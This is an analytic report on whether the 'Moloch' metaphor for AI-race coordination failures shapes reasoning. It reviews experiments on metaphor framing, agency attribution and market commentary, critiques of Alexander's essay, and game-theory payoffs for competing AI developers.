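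| What participants saw and did | Answers | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several vivid phrases, own proposal (2011) | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence, own proposal (2011) | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Word shown separately before the report, own proposal (2011) | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, choice of a topic to investigate (2011) | 178 | 40% | 22% |
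| One word in the last sentence, choice of a topic to investigate (2011) | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| One word in the first sentence, choice of the best measure (2013) | 939 | 42% | 31% |

Few people thought the metaphor had influenced them. When asked which part of the report had mattered most, 3% to 15% of participants in the 2011 experiments named the metaphor, and most of the others named the crime statistics. In two of the 2013 experiments, just over half of the participants could not remember whether they had read "beast" or "virus", but the metaphor affected them as much as it affected those who remembered.

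In the 2011 paper, the metaphor shifted answers by about 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only about 8. This ranking did not hold in the 2013 data, where the metaphor made a difference of 11 points and Republicans were more than 20 points likelier than Democrats or Independents to choose enforcement. Republicans showed little sign of being swayed by the metaphor, perhaps because they already had firm views about crime.

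### Four experiments without an effect

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) criticises this work on three grounds. Even the report with the one-word metaphor contained other metaphors, such as a city that had "succumbed to" crime, which might have kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds. No comparison group read a version without a metaphor. The original researchers also did not ask participants for their opinions before showing them the report, so they could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

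Steen and colleagues wrote six versions of the text, which called crime a beast, a virus or simply a "problem", each with or without the supporting metaphors. They ran the experiment in Dutch with 253 people, moving the story to the real city of Almere, and then in English with 259 Americans. Participants ranked five measures before and after reading. Each person's score was the number of enforcement measures among their top two.

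The metaphor made no detectable difference in either country, with or without supporting phrases. Reading about crime raised the average score from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American one, by similar amounts for all versions. A reader who became tougher on crime after the beast text might therefore have done so after any alarming text about crime. A third experiment, with 252 Americans, left out the opening questions in case they had influenced the later answers, and it also found no effect of the metaphor.

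These experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that each of their first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect if one existed, but only a 27% or 28% chance of detecting a small one. They needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a fourth experiment with 1,026.

Based on the scores, a small effect would have put the beast average about 0.18 above the virus average on the scale from 0 to 2, assuming the neutral version fell halfway between the two metaphors. The actual averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version, "problem". The beast average was therefore 0.04 below the virus average, the opposite of the predicted direction.

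### Is a neighbourhood watch tough on crime?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), that the problem lay in how Steen and colleagues had classified the answers. Steen and colleagues had counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, as the 2013 paper had. In 2014, Thibodeau and Boroditsky collected new ratings of the measures from 242 people, on a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement. Neighbourhood watch scored 37, down from 59 in the earlier survey of 35 people, while the ratings of the other measures had hardly changed.

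The classification of neighbourhood watch mattered because many participants chose it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from 526 new participants with data from people in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who had read the original text with the beast or virus metaphor. Under the old classification, the virus metaphor seemed to make people tougher on crime. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, 34% of the beast readers chose enforcement, compared with 30% of the virus readers.

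The new classification is reasonable, since it rests on more raters from about the same time as the experiments, but the result is weak. Those percentages represent 144 of 423 and 134 of 453 people, and comparing them directly gives a p-value of about 0.16. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported 0.041, from a statistical model that also accounted for factors such as age and party, with an algorithm choosing which factors to include.

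The evidence that the metaphor affected readers' choices is firmer. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 32% of the virus readers and 20% of the beast readers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The difference exists however neighbourhood watch is classified, but whether it supports the original theory depends on that classification.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a simpler experiment in which 521 people chose between street patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61% of those who read about crime as a beast and 53% of those who read about it as a virus. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a test of whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could still be due to chance, even in this cleaner experiment.

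People who rated the opening sentences thought the neutral one, "Crime is a problem", made crime sound much less severe than "beast" or "virus" did (58 out of 100, against almost 80). "Horrific problem" sounded about as severe as the metaphors but much more conventional. Comparing "Moloch" with "coordination failure" would raise the same difficulty, because the plain term is likely to sound milder as well as less metaphorical.

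Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment with 115 people, mostly students. Beast readers again proposed enforcement more often. The p-value was 0.034 on a one-tailed test, which ignores differences in the unexpected direction, and would be about 0.07 on the usual two-tailed test. The researchers also left out the 26% of participants who had proposed equal amounts of enforcement and reform. When they included these participants, the difference was no longer significant.

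The crime experiments make it likely that a metaphor can change which measure some people prefer. The effect is probably closer to the 5 to 8 points found in the 2015 experiments than to the famous 18 points of the original work. It also seems to depend on which measures are listed and how people interpret them.

### What r = 0.09 means

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it depends less on any one text about crime. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) compared metaphorical with literal messages and found an average correlation of r = 0.07 between reading the metaphor and agreeing with the message. Studies from 2001 to 2015 give a similar average of r = 0.09, with a range of 0.06 to 0.12 after allowing for error.

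On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose 400 people vote on a proposal, half after reading a metaphorical case for it and half after reading a literal one, and the vote splits evenly overall. An r of 0.09 means that 109 of the 200 metaphor readers vote yes, compared with 91 of the 200 literal readers. With this gap of 9 percentage points, as many as 91 of every 100 people may have voted the same way whichever version they read. The wording accounts for less than 1% of the variation in votes (0.09 squared is 0.0081).

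*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants in total. It measured the effect as d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. For small effects, d is about twice r. The table translates the results into the same imaginary vote.

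| Studies combined | Effect | Yes votes among 200 metaphor readers | Yes votes among 200 literal readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sopory and Dillard, all conditions | r = 0.07 | 107 | 93 |
| Sopory and Dillard, best conditions | r = 0.42 | 142 | 58 |
| Studies from 2001 to 2015 | r = 0.09 | 109 | 91 |
| Brugman and colleagues, all studies | d = 0.11 | about 105 | about 95 |
| Brugman and colleagues, metaphorical words | d = 0.04 | about 102 | about 98 |
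| Brugman and colleagues, metaphorical concepts | d = 0.22 | about 111 | about 89 |

Brugman and colleagues included Steen and colleagues' four experiments but not the 2011 beast and virus studies, which had no literal version. Comparing two opposing metaphors should in any case show a larger difference than comparing a metaphor with a literal version.

The difference between words and concepts matters for Moloch. To study metaphorical words, researchers change a few expressions in a text, for example by writing that the euro is "under fire". In a study of concepts, the metaphor organises the whole message. A news story can treat an election as a game by concentrating on who is ahead in the polls, without any sporting words. Such stories had a larger effect than changes in wording, but a story about polls may also contain different facts from a story about policies, so some of the extra effect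 may come from those facts and not from the metaphor.

Writing "Moloch" once in an otherwise plain memo only changes a word, but *Meditations on Moloch* comes closer to using a metaphorical concept because much of the essay is organised around the demon.

Brugman and colleagues also found that metaphorical words had a larger effect on beliefs, such as how threatening something is or who is to blame (d = 0.27), than on attitudes, such as support for a policy (d = 0.03). They found no reliable effect on people's intentions, though only ten studies had measured them. If this carries over to AI, the name Moloch would be more likely to change how someone sees the danger than what they want to do about it.

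Even these modest averages may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which would happen if journals were less likely to publish small studies that found no effect. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, although this difference could be due to chance.

Reviews of the wider field are also cautious. *Framing social policy preferences*, which covers framing of all kinds, reports that about 30% of the experiments it surveyed found clear effects, 9% found none and most had mixed results. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) call linguistic framing powerful but "not inevitable", since people can always reframe an issue for themselves or for others. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that analyses of political language typically reported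 strong effects while experiments did not. This is partly because they looked at different metaphors, but it is still a reason to be cautious about claims based only on reading what people wrote about Moloch.

*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the wording also affected language models, which recommended harsher policies on crime when it was described as a beast and leaned towards social programmes when it was described as a virus. The models may have learned this pattern from human writing, but their answers do not measure human judgement.

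### Does Moloch meet the conditions for a strong effect?

Sopory and Dillard's figure of 0.42 applies to a single metaphor that is new to the audience, comes early in the message, is not extended and describes a familiar subject. They tested seven features, and choosing the best combination afterwards tends to exaggerate an effect. Still, their list is useful for checking whether Moloch should be unusually persuasive.

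Alexander's essay meets the condition that the metaphor come early, because the name is in the title. A speaker who mentions the name halfway through an interview would not meet it. The essay clearly fails the condition that the metaphor not be extended, because Alexander gives the demon worshippers, bargains, flames and rival gods. That second condition is uncertain, however. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suspect that extending a metaphor makes it more powerful, while Steen and colleagues found in their experiments that adding supporting metaphors made no difference.

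Newcomers find the name Moloch new but may never have thought about coordination failures, while specialists know the subject well but have heard the name many times. The people who best fit both conditions already understood competition between AI developers and were meeting Moloch for the first time, as many of Alexander's readers may have been in 2014. Sopory and Dillard's familiarity condition concerns only the subject of the metaphor, but the source can be unfamiliar too. Everyone has some idea of what to do about a wild beast, whereas Arkimedz had to look up Moloch.

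Fresh metaphors may also persuade indirectly, by making people like the text more. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, showed people an invented newspaper article calling for the United Nations to intervene in a conflict. It warned that a whole region could be "trapped" in war (a conventional metaphor), "entangled" in it (meant as a fresh metaphor) or "involved" in it (literal wording). In the longer version of the article, fresh metaphors improved people's opinion of the text's quality, which in turn made them more favourable to the policy. In two experiments with a shorter version, the wording influenced support through how new the language seemed and how much people enjoyed the text. Someone might likewise take Alexander's argument more seriously because they enjoy reading the essay, even if they never imagine a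 demon with plans.

The crime studies differ from the Moloch case in two other ways. Most readers paid little attention to "beast" or "virus", but Moloch is hard to overlook, and Alexander tells his readers that the demon is not real. This openness might make readers wary. It might also strengthen the metaphor's effect, since Steen and colleagues cite evidence that metaphors persuade more when readers recognise them as metaphors.

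The other difference is that beasts and viruses both cause harm without human intentions, so comparing them does not show what happens when a writer attributes an outcome to a being with a will instead of to incentives. Experiments on agent metaphors in market commentary, on blame and on the wording of the AI "race" come closer to testing this.

### From first-time readers to specialists

Participants in the crime experiments spent about five minutes on a fictional city and answered immediately after reading. The experiments show that a word can influence a first answer, but they do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day or persists after an argument with a colleague.

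Specialists might be harder to sway because they already have opinions. In Steen and colleagues' first two experiments, people who had preferred enforcement before reading had much higher odds than others of choosing it afterwards, about 7 times as high in the Netherlands and 14 times as high in the United States. An AI researcher who has thought through the payoffs of a race can also reason from those payoffs rather than from a metaphor. But expertise may not always protect people. Steen and colleagues mention earlier research in which framing influenced people who knew little about politics, and other research in which it influenced those who knew something. Brugman and colleagues could not settle the question because too few studies had measured political knowledge.

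Years of use could also make the effect larger. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky let people choose what to investigate, those who had read about crime as a beast were more likely to ask about police and prisons, and those who had read about it as a virus were more likely to ask about schools and the economy. If people keep looking for information that fits a metaphor, a small initial difference could grow. Someone who thinks of coordination failure as an enemy might read more about how to defeat it and less about contracts or audits. This is a plausible guess, but an experiment with one text and one question cannot test it. When a study exposed people to a message repeatedly, Brugman and colleagues counted only the first exposure. *War in the Abstract* (2026) describes a design with more repetition, in which each person read 40 scientific abstracts, half of them with war language such as "combat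 the disease". But they read them all in one session, which is very different from using a term at work for ten years.

The metaphor may also lose its effect with repeated use. For people who use the name every week, "Moloch" may now mean no more than "coordination failure". Lakoff and Johnson, however, think everyday metaphors shape thought precisely because people no longer notice them. An experiment that shows specialists the name once cannot decide between these views. It would probably find no effect whether the name had never influenced them or had already changed their thinking as much as it could years ago.

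Specialists also choose their own words, while participants in an experiment read the version they are assigned. A researcher who already believes that competition is nearly unstoppable may like the name Moloch for that reason. If people who use the name are more pessimistic than people who don't, they may have been pessimistic before they adopted it.

The criminologist George Kelling and the economist Paul Krugman have each blamed a metaphor for poor decisions, but to show that it was responsible, they would need to know what the same people would have done without it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky retell Kelling's story of a serial rapist who attacked 11 girls over 15 months. The police had information that could have prevented some of the attacks if they had shared it with the public, but they kept it secret to set traps for him. Kelling blamed their image of themselves as hunters. In 2010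 Krugman similarly complained that talk of "jump-starting" the American economy encouraged politicians to settle for short-term measures. Both explanations are believable, but the police may also have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect, and politicians have other reasons to like quick measures.

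## Why a process with a will looks unstoppable

The crime experiments did not test whether a metaphor affects people differently when it gives the process a will. Someone who pictures competition as a being that wants companies to drop their safeguards may expect it to continue until no safeguards are left. Psychologists have studied how readily people see an agent where there is none and how long they expect an agent to keep going.

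### Triangles with motives

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 women students a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. Two saw birds, and most of the others saw people. Nineteen told a connected story, often about a man who fights a rival over a woman.

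The researchers told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, domineering or something similar. Most of the few who thought the other shapes had provoked it still gave it a bad character. The instruction explains why these students saw people, but not why they agreed so closely about the triangle's character. Heider and Simmel attributed this agreement to its movements, since it kept hitting the small triangle until the small one stood motionless against a wall. A third group of 44 students watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more, including one in which Man escapes from a cell that represents Fate but loses Woman to Evil.

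The students had some basis for what they described, because Heider and Simmel had moved the cardboard shapes frame by frame in ways that looked like chasing and fighting. In later experiments of this kind, according to *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, people's use of words for intentions depends on whether the shapes bounce about separately or move in response to each other. *The social brain*, a review article, adds that even a shapeless object seems to have intentions if it appears to move in response to what a person does or says.

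Competition supplies that cue all the time. If a company delays a release and a rival overtakes it, the loss looks like punishment for the delay, even though the rival may have set its release date months before.

The same review reports that even infants expect a moving agent to reach its goal in a sensible way, for instance by the shortest path. Adults expect this too. They expect a person who wants to get past a wall to look for a gate, but they don't expect that of a rolling ball. Anyone who thinks of competition as a person will therefore expect it to get round a new law, which makes it look harder to stop. Companies do look for loopholes, so the expectation may be right, but how hard they look depends on what a loophole is worth to them.

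### A queen who gives no orders

People also tend to assume that somebody is in charge of a pattern. The education researcher Mitchel Resnick named this assumption the "centralized mindset" in *Beyond the Centralized Mindset*. Resnick, Bruckman and Martin (1996) use the example of an ant colony's foraging trails, which form without the queen's direction, though most people suppose she directs them. An ant that finds food leaves a scent on its way home, other ants follow the scent and add to it, and the trail fades when the food runs out. Resnick built a programming environment in which school students could write rules for many individual creatures and watch what the rules produced together. His short description of it, *StarLogo* (1996), lists market economies beside ant colonies as systems that people find hard to understand.

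Resnick was writing about people who mistakenly believe that the queen literally gives orders, whereas hardly anyone who says "Moloch" believes in a demon. His work still helps explain why the name appeals to people, because the name answers a question they were already inclined to ask. Alexander asked who keeps a hated system going, and people expect the answer to a "who" question to be a person.

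The learning scientist Michelene Chi explains such mistakes more specifically. She argues that people have a ready-made pattern for direct processes, in which somebody sets out to do something and a chain of events leads to the result. They lack one for emergent processes, in which many parts follow their own rules and together produce a result that nobody intended. Students learning about diffusion, for example, often say that dye molecules move towards clear water because they want more room.

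Suppose a glass of water has 100 dye molecules in its left half and 20 in its right, and each molecule has a 10% chance of crossing to the other side every second. In the first second, about 10 cross to the right and 2 cross to the left, so the right half gains about 8. The dye spreads without any molecule wanting to spread. Once each half has 60, about 6 cross each way every second, so the spreading stops even though the molecules keep moving.

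Someone who thinks the dye wants to spread gets the direction right, but has no reason to expect it to stop at 60. The race to the bottom in testing times resembles the dye in that no company is aiming for less testing across the industry, but each company does aim to release first. Leaving out those aims would be as misleading as adding a demon.

### What a climbing index does to a forecast

The experiment closest to the Moloch case is about the stock market. *Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) compares two ways of describing a price. "The Nasdaq climbed higher" is an agent metaphor, which presents a change as the deliberate act of a living thing. "The Nasdaq was pushed higher" is an object metaphor, which presents the same change as the movement of an object under outside forces. The study used indices rather than single companies because "Apple picked up its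 pace" could be shorthand for what Apple's staff had done. The Nasdaq index covers thousands of companies that do not act together, so its name, like Moloch's, does not refer to anyone who could have a plan.

They based their prediction on earlier research about how people judge other people. Observers tend to attribute a person's behavior to lasting traits, so they expect it to continue more than it really does. Basketball spectators who have seen a player score several times in a row overestimate the chance that the player will score again. If an agent metaphor leads readers to think of an index as a person, they should expect today's rise or fall to continue tomorrow. Economists treat daily market movements as close to a random walk, in which today's change doesn't help predict tomorrow's, so this expectation is a mistake.

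Students at Cornell University acted as investors. Each student saw six days of Nasdaq trading, three rising and three falling, and read a short comment on each day. Depending on the group, the comments used agent metaphors, object metaphors or plain wording. Some students saw the day's prices as a line on a chart, and others saw them in a table. The students then forecast the next day's close on a scale from 1 (much lower) through 4 (the same) to 7 (much higher).

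The average forecast after a rise, minus the average forecast after a fall, measures how much readers expected trends to continue. Readers who saw no connection between one day and the next would score 0.

| Wording of the comment | Forecast after a rise (chart) | Forecast after a fall (chart) | Difference (chart) | Difference (number table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphor | 4.73 | 3.22 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
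| Object metaphor | 4.28 | 3.73 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphor | 4.37 | 3.95 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

When students saw a chart, those who had read agent metaphors expected trends to continue about three times as much as the others did. The effect held for falling trends as well as rising ones, which matters for Moloch because a multipolar trap is a story of decline. Object metaphors had about the same effect as no metaphor at all, so the difference came from the agent metaphors rather than from figurative language in general. When students saw a table of numbers instead of a chart, agent metaphors made no significant difference.

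That contrast is less solid than it looks. An effect can be significant with charts but not with tables even if its size is about the same in both, so the researchers also needed to test whether the two effects differed. For the students' own forecasts, that test gave a p-value above 0.10.

Morris and colleagues used this contrast to reject a simpler explanation, that the students never pictured a living thing and only took "climbed" as a sign that the commentator expected the rise to continue. In that case, the researchers argued, the wording should have worked equally well with numbers.

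The students' other answers fit the simpler explanation quite well. Before giving their own forecast, they said what they thought the commentator expected, and the wording affected this answer far more than it affected their own forecast. When the researchers statistically controlled for that answer, the wording no longer made a detectable difference to the students' own forecasts. Much of the effect seems to have come from students guessing what the commentator thought.

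The number of participants is also unclear. Morris and colleagues report 64 students, but their statistics imply about 108. Their main tests compare four groups and have 104 degrees of freedom, which is the number of participants minus the number of groups. With 64 students, they would have 60.

If readers were taking the metaphor as a hint about the speaker's views, its effect on AI debates would depend on who is speaking. A listener who hears a well-informed researcher say that Moloch is driving AI development might conclude that the researcher thinks the race is close to hopeless, and become more pessimistic. Deferring to an expert can be sensible, but it misleads the listener if the researcher used the name only because it is vivid and didn't mean to make a forecast.

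A competition also differs from a random walk because the incentives that caused today's cut in testing may still exist tomorrow, so people could be right to expect the trend to continue. The experiment makes it plausible that agent wording strengthens this expectation, but whether it becomes too strong depends on the facts about the competition.

### Leaps, slides and a moody salesman

Morris and colleagues found that stock market commentators used proportionally more agent metaphors on days when the market rose and more object metaphors on days when it fell. Their sample was 1,454 descriptions of the three main American indices from a CNBC programme in the first half of 2000. In a second sample from the following winter, the most common verbs for a steady rise were "jumped" and "climbed", and for a steady fall they were "fell" and "tumbled".

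Commentators might have described rises in more active terms because they were pleased about them. To check this, the researchers asked 70 Stanford students to describe charts aloud, telling some of them that the line tracked California's energy shortages, so that a rise was bad news. These students still described rises in more active terms than falls. Morris and colleagues suggest that upward movement looks alive because things in nature that go up by themselves are usually alive.

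By this pattern, people should describe a fall in safety standards as a slide or a slippery slope. "Moloch" is an exception because it gives a decline a will. Charts of AI progress usually show a steady rise, and in the market studies people used agent metaphors most often for steady rises. This might be one reason people so easily talk about AI progress as if it were heading somewhere on purpose, though none of these studies used such charts.

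However, an agent doesn't always look unstoppable. Morris and colleagues point out that a phrase like "finally reached its 3,000 target" presents the index as an agent that has already met its goal, which gives no reason to expect a further rise. Some object metaphors do suggest that a trend will continue, such as a market that "rolled downhill gaining a head of speed".

Their best example is Mr. Market, a character the investor Benjamin Graham invented for his readers. Mr. Market comes to the door every day with an offer to sell a company. On manic days he asks far more than it is worth, and on depressed days far less. Graham gave the market more personality so that people would stop reading meaning into each day's prices. People who think of the market as Mr. Market expect his mood to change by the next day.

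In Alexander's essay, Moloch "always and everywhere offers the same deal", and this constancy probably does more to make him seem unbeatable than the fact that he has a mind. A writer who wanted a less fatalistic metaphor could give him changing moods or an appetite that can be satisfied. That version might be closer to how companies behave, since their eagerness to race varies with money, public opinion and recent accidents.

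### Does competition always win?

Whether Moloch is unstoppable is a question about competition, and Alexander's critics have treated it as one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, traces the despair to the intuition that if a sacrifice would make anyone more competitive, everyone has to make it, because those who refuse will lose to those who make it. He thinks people who reason this way treat the world as if it were close to perfect competition.

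In economics, perfect competition is a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, complete information and no costs of moving anything. Under these conditions the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, which leaves a seller nothing to spend on anything else. Suppose a company sells a service for $100 that costs it $80 to provide. It can spend $5 per sale on extra safety testing and still keep $15. If rivals force the price down to $80, the company loses $5 on every sale with the same testing, so it has to drop the testing or eventually go out of business. Writers on this subject call the original $20 margin "slack".

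Real markets rarely come near this, and Zvi goes through Alexander's fourteen cases to show how much has survived. Poisons do not keep turning up in coffee. People who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly often manage to cooperate. Local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike. The United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on their armies, which would not happen in an unlimited arms race. He makes an exception for Congress, and admits that his reply about education, that people do occasionally learn something, is a bit of a cop-out. For the rest, he thinks such a long run of good results cannot be luck.

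The list is good evidence against the claim that competition always destroys everything of value. It is weaker evidence about what competition would do without restraints, because several of the examples depend on them. Food regulators and lawsuits, for instance, help keep poison out of coffee, and Alexander had named coordination as one of the things that limit the traps. The two writers disagree less about the facts than about what needs explaining. Alexander is puzzled that anything good survives, while Zvi considers this normal and wants to know how people manage it.

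A harmful race also doesn't require perfect competition. The game in the first payoff table has only two companies, and they still end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. They don't fall to 0, because they stop making sacrifices when giving up more would bring no further advantage. How much is left at that point varies from game to game. Zvi's argument is strong against people who expect the loss of everything, but it doesn't help the two companies recover the unit each of them lost.

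Zvi also uses the gods Moloch and Elua. He writes that Elua has been beating Moloch throughout human history, and describes a "Moloch's Army" of people who admire sacrifice for its own sake, though he says he has not yet justified that part. So a writer can personify coordination failure as Moloch and still think Moloch usually loses.

The blogger who replied to Alexander that people need to be only slightly unselfish also objects that Alexander's examples leave out most of what people do when they get stuck. In the country of electric shocks, he imagines a citizen who tells the family over dinner that the system is nonsense. They agree, and they do not kill the citizen because they are family. Each of them then tells a friend, and the rule eventually collapses. He also cites research that found no race to the bottom in pollution control or environmental certification, though he grants that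 some evidence of one exists in labour law.

The dinner-table story works only if each listener is almost certain to keep the secret. If each has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, a citizen who tells ten people has about a 60% chance that none of them talks (0.95^10). With twenty people, the chance is about 36%. Dissent does spread this way under real dictatorships, but informers slow it down. The objection works better where people don't risk execution for speaking up. An AI company that proposes a joint safety standard, for example, risks some embarrassment if the others refuse.

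Both replies rely on slack. Unselfish people can act on their feelings only if doing so does not ruin them, and decent companies can survive in a market only while there is some profit to spare. Alexander expects technology to remove that slack.

His critics largely concede the point about the long run. Zvi writes that saying "not today" to Moloch will not be enough against an artificial general intelligence or another very powerful optimising process. He objects that people talk as if this had already happened. The other blogger likewise sets aside superintelligence and self-copying minds as problems that nobody knows how to solve, and considers people mostly safe until they arrive. He was writing in 2015 and Zvi in 2019, when such systems seemed further off than they do now.

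A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* offers a geometrical version of Alexander's worry. The commenter treats what makes a company competitive as one direction in a space and what serves the common good as another. If the two directions partly overlap, competition can settle at a point where some of the common good remains. But two randomly chosen directions tend to overlap less as the number of dimensions grows. The typical overlap in n dimensions is about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four dimensions and 0.1 for a hundred. If technology keeps adding new ways to compete, fewer of them may happen to benefit anyone else.

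The mathematics is right, but companies do not compete in random directions. Customers, employees and courts push them towards some directions and away from others. The argument therefore applies best where nobody outside the company can see what it is doing, as with the hidden pesticide in Alexander's coffee story.

AI development today is far from perfect competition. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, their products differ, and investors' money lets them spend more than they earn. The brief or partial pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would have been impossible for companies with no slack. How much longer the pauses could have lasted is unknown, and depends on each company's lead, its investors' patience and what it expects its rivals to do. Picturing competition as a demon doesn't help us estimate any of these.

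### When the demon predicts well

Describing something as an agent can be a good way to predict what it will do. In one such method, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, a person treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Most people who play chess against a computer do this. They cannot follow the program's calculations, but they can predict that it will move its queen out of danger, because a player who wanted to win would do so. For Dennett, anything people can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, in the ordinary sense.

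Asking what Moloch wants is a workable way to predict what happens in the fish farm example. Someone who imagines a demon that hates clean water will predict that the owners disconnect their filters, that a voluntary pact breaks down, and that getting everyone to reconnect for a single day would change nothing. The same predictions follow from the payoffs, but imagining the demon is a faster way to reach them.

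The demon metaphor fails for the country of electric shocks. A demon who wanted people to suffer would start the shocks again the morning after everyone had stopped. Based on the payoffs, the shocks would not resume, because nobody would be left to enforce the rules. A reader who relies on the metaphor for both cases will expect the shock country to be as hard to free as the lake.

A small change to the lake example also shows the problem. Suppose a farm's waste cost its own owner $301 a month instead of $1. An owner who disconnected the filter would then save $300 but lose $301, so every owner would keep it on, and the same self-interested competition would leave the lake clean. A demon with a fixed desire for dirty water could not explain both results. In both cases the farmers end up at a Nash equilibrium, which may be terrible or very good.

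Biologists have had a similar argument about evolution. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha separates two habits that are easy to confuse: treating an organism as an agent, as when a biologist says that a bird is trying to protect its eggs, and treating natural selection itself as an agent that picks the best designs. Okasha is more sympathetic to the first, provided that the organism's parts work towards a common goal. Some mice do not meet this condition. They carry genes that disable sperm lacking those genes, which helps the genes spread through the population but makes the males that carry them less fertile, so it makes little sense to ask what such a mouse's body is trying to achieve.

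By this standard, describing a company as an agent works better than describing competition as one. A company has managers whose job is to keep its parts working towards shared goals, so "OpenAI wants to release first" may predict much of what the company does, though less when its staff are at odds. Moloch corresponds to natural selection itself, and the example of the two lakes shows that competition has no single goal that a will could correspond to.

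The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is more suspicious of the whole practice. He distinguishes stories about a large, kindly agent who arranges things for the best from stories about hidden agents with their own plans, such as demons and selfish genes. He calls the habit of seeing such schemes everywhere in evolution "Darwinian paranoia", a phrase he takes from the biologist Richard Francis. Such stories engage the skills people use to work out what others are plotting, so they can feel like explanations before they have explained anything. Alexander's essay has both kinds of agent, with Moloch as the schemer and the Gardener as the kindly planner.

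Alexander says his demon is meant to have the reverse effect, by making readers notice how little the system resembles an agent. The market experiment gives some reason to doubt this. None of the students can have believed that the Nasdaq was alive, yet those who read that it had acted like a living thing made different forecasts. But "climbed" is an ordinary word, so they probably never noticed the metaphor. Morris and colleagues mention research in which people suppressed a metaphor's literal meaning once they were aware of it, and every reader of Alexander's essay is aware of Moloch. His defence is therefore more believable for those readers than for people who pick up the name from a headline or a podcast title.

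One reader, the blogger kylescot, describes the effect Alexander hoped for. He writes in *But actually, egregores* that personifying these processes "as a Big Bad got me taking them more seriously". He began to think about his social media habits, and about processes that might work against his interests even if everybody involved meant well. He responded to the drama while understanding that there was no villain. A single account, from someone who liked the idea enough to write about it, cannot show how common this response is. A researcher could find out more by telling people the story of the shock country, including the demon for only half of them, and asking what happens the morning after everyone in the country stops.

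## What is taken to be the problem

Alexander used the name Moloch for both the country of electric shocks and the fish farms. One day of joint disobedience would free the country, but the fish farms would soon be dirty again after a cleanup. People use the name just as loosely for AI companies. Two companies might rush because each gains by rushing, because each fears that the other will rush, or because both have misjudged the danger. These causes differ, but an observer sees the same race each time, and "Moloch" describes every case equally well.

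### Three games that can end in a race

The table shows one company's payoffs in three games. Its rival faces the same payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is the game from the start of this report, and the other two differ from it in some of their payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Race that harms its winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast while the rival is careful | 4 | 3 | 1 |
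| Careful while the rival is fast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both fast | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Better choice if the rival is careful | fast | careful | careful |
| Better choice if the rival is fast | fast | fast | careful |

The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. In this game, a company with a careful rival earns 4 by being careful too and only 3 by rushing, so it has no incentive to rush. If the rival rushes, a careful company earns 1 and a rushing one earns 2. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one where both companies are careful and one where both rush, and the companies can be stuck in the second even though both would earn more in the first.

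A company's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful earns 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, which is 1 + 3*p*. Going fast earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Being careful is better when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* is more than one half. At 60%, being careful earns 2.8 and going fast earns 2.6. At 40%, being careful earns 2.2 and going fast earns 2.4. The obstacle is mistrust, which makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may rush only because it expects the other to rush.

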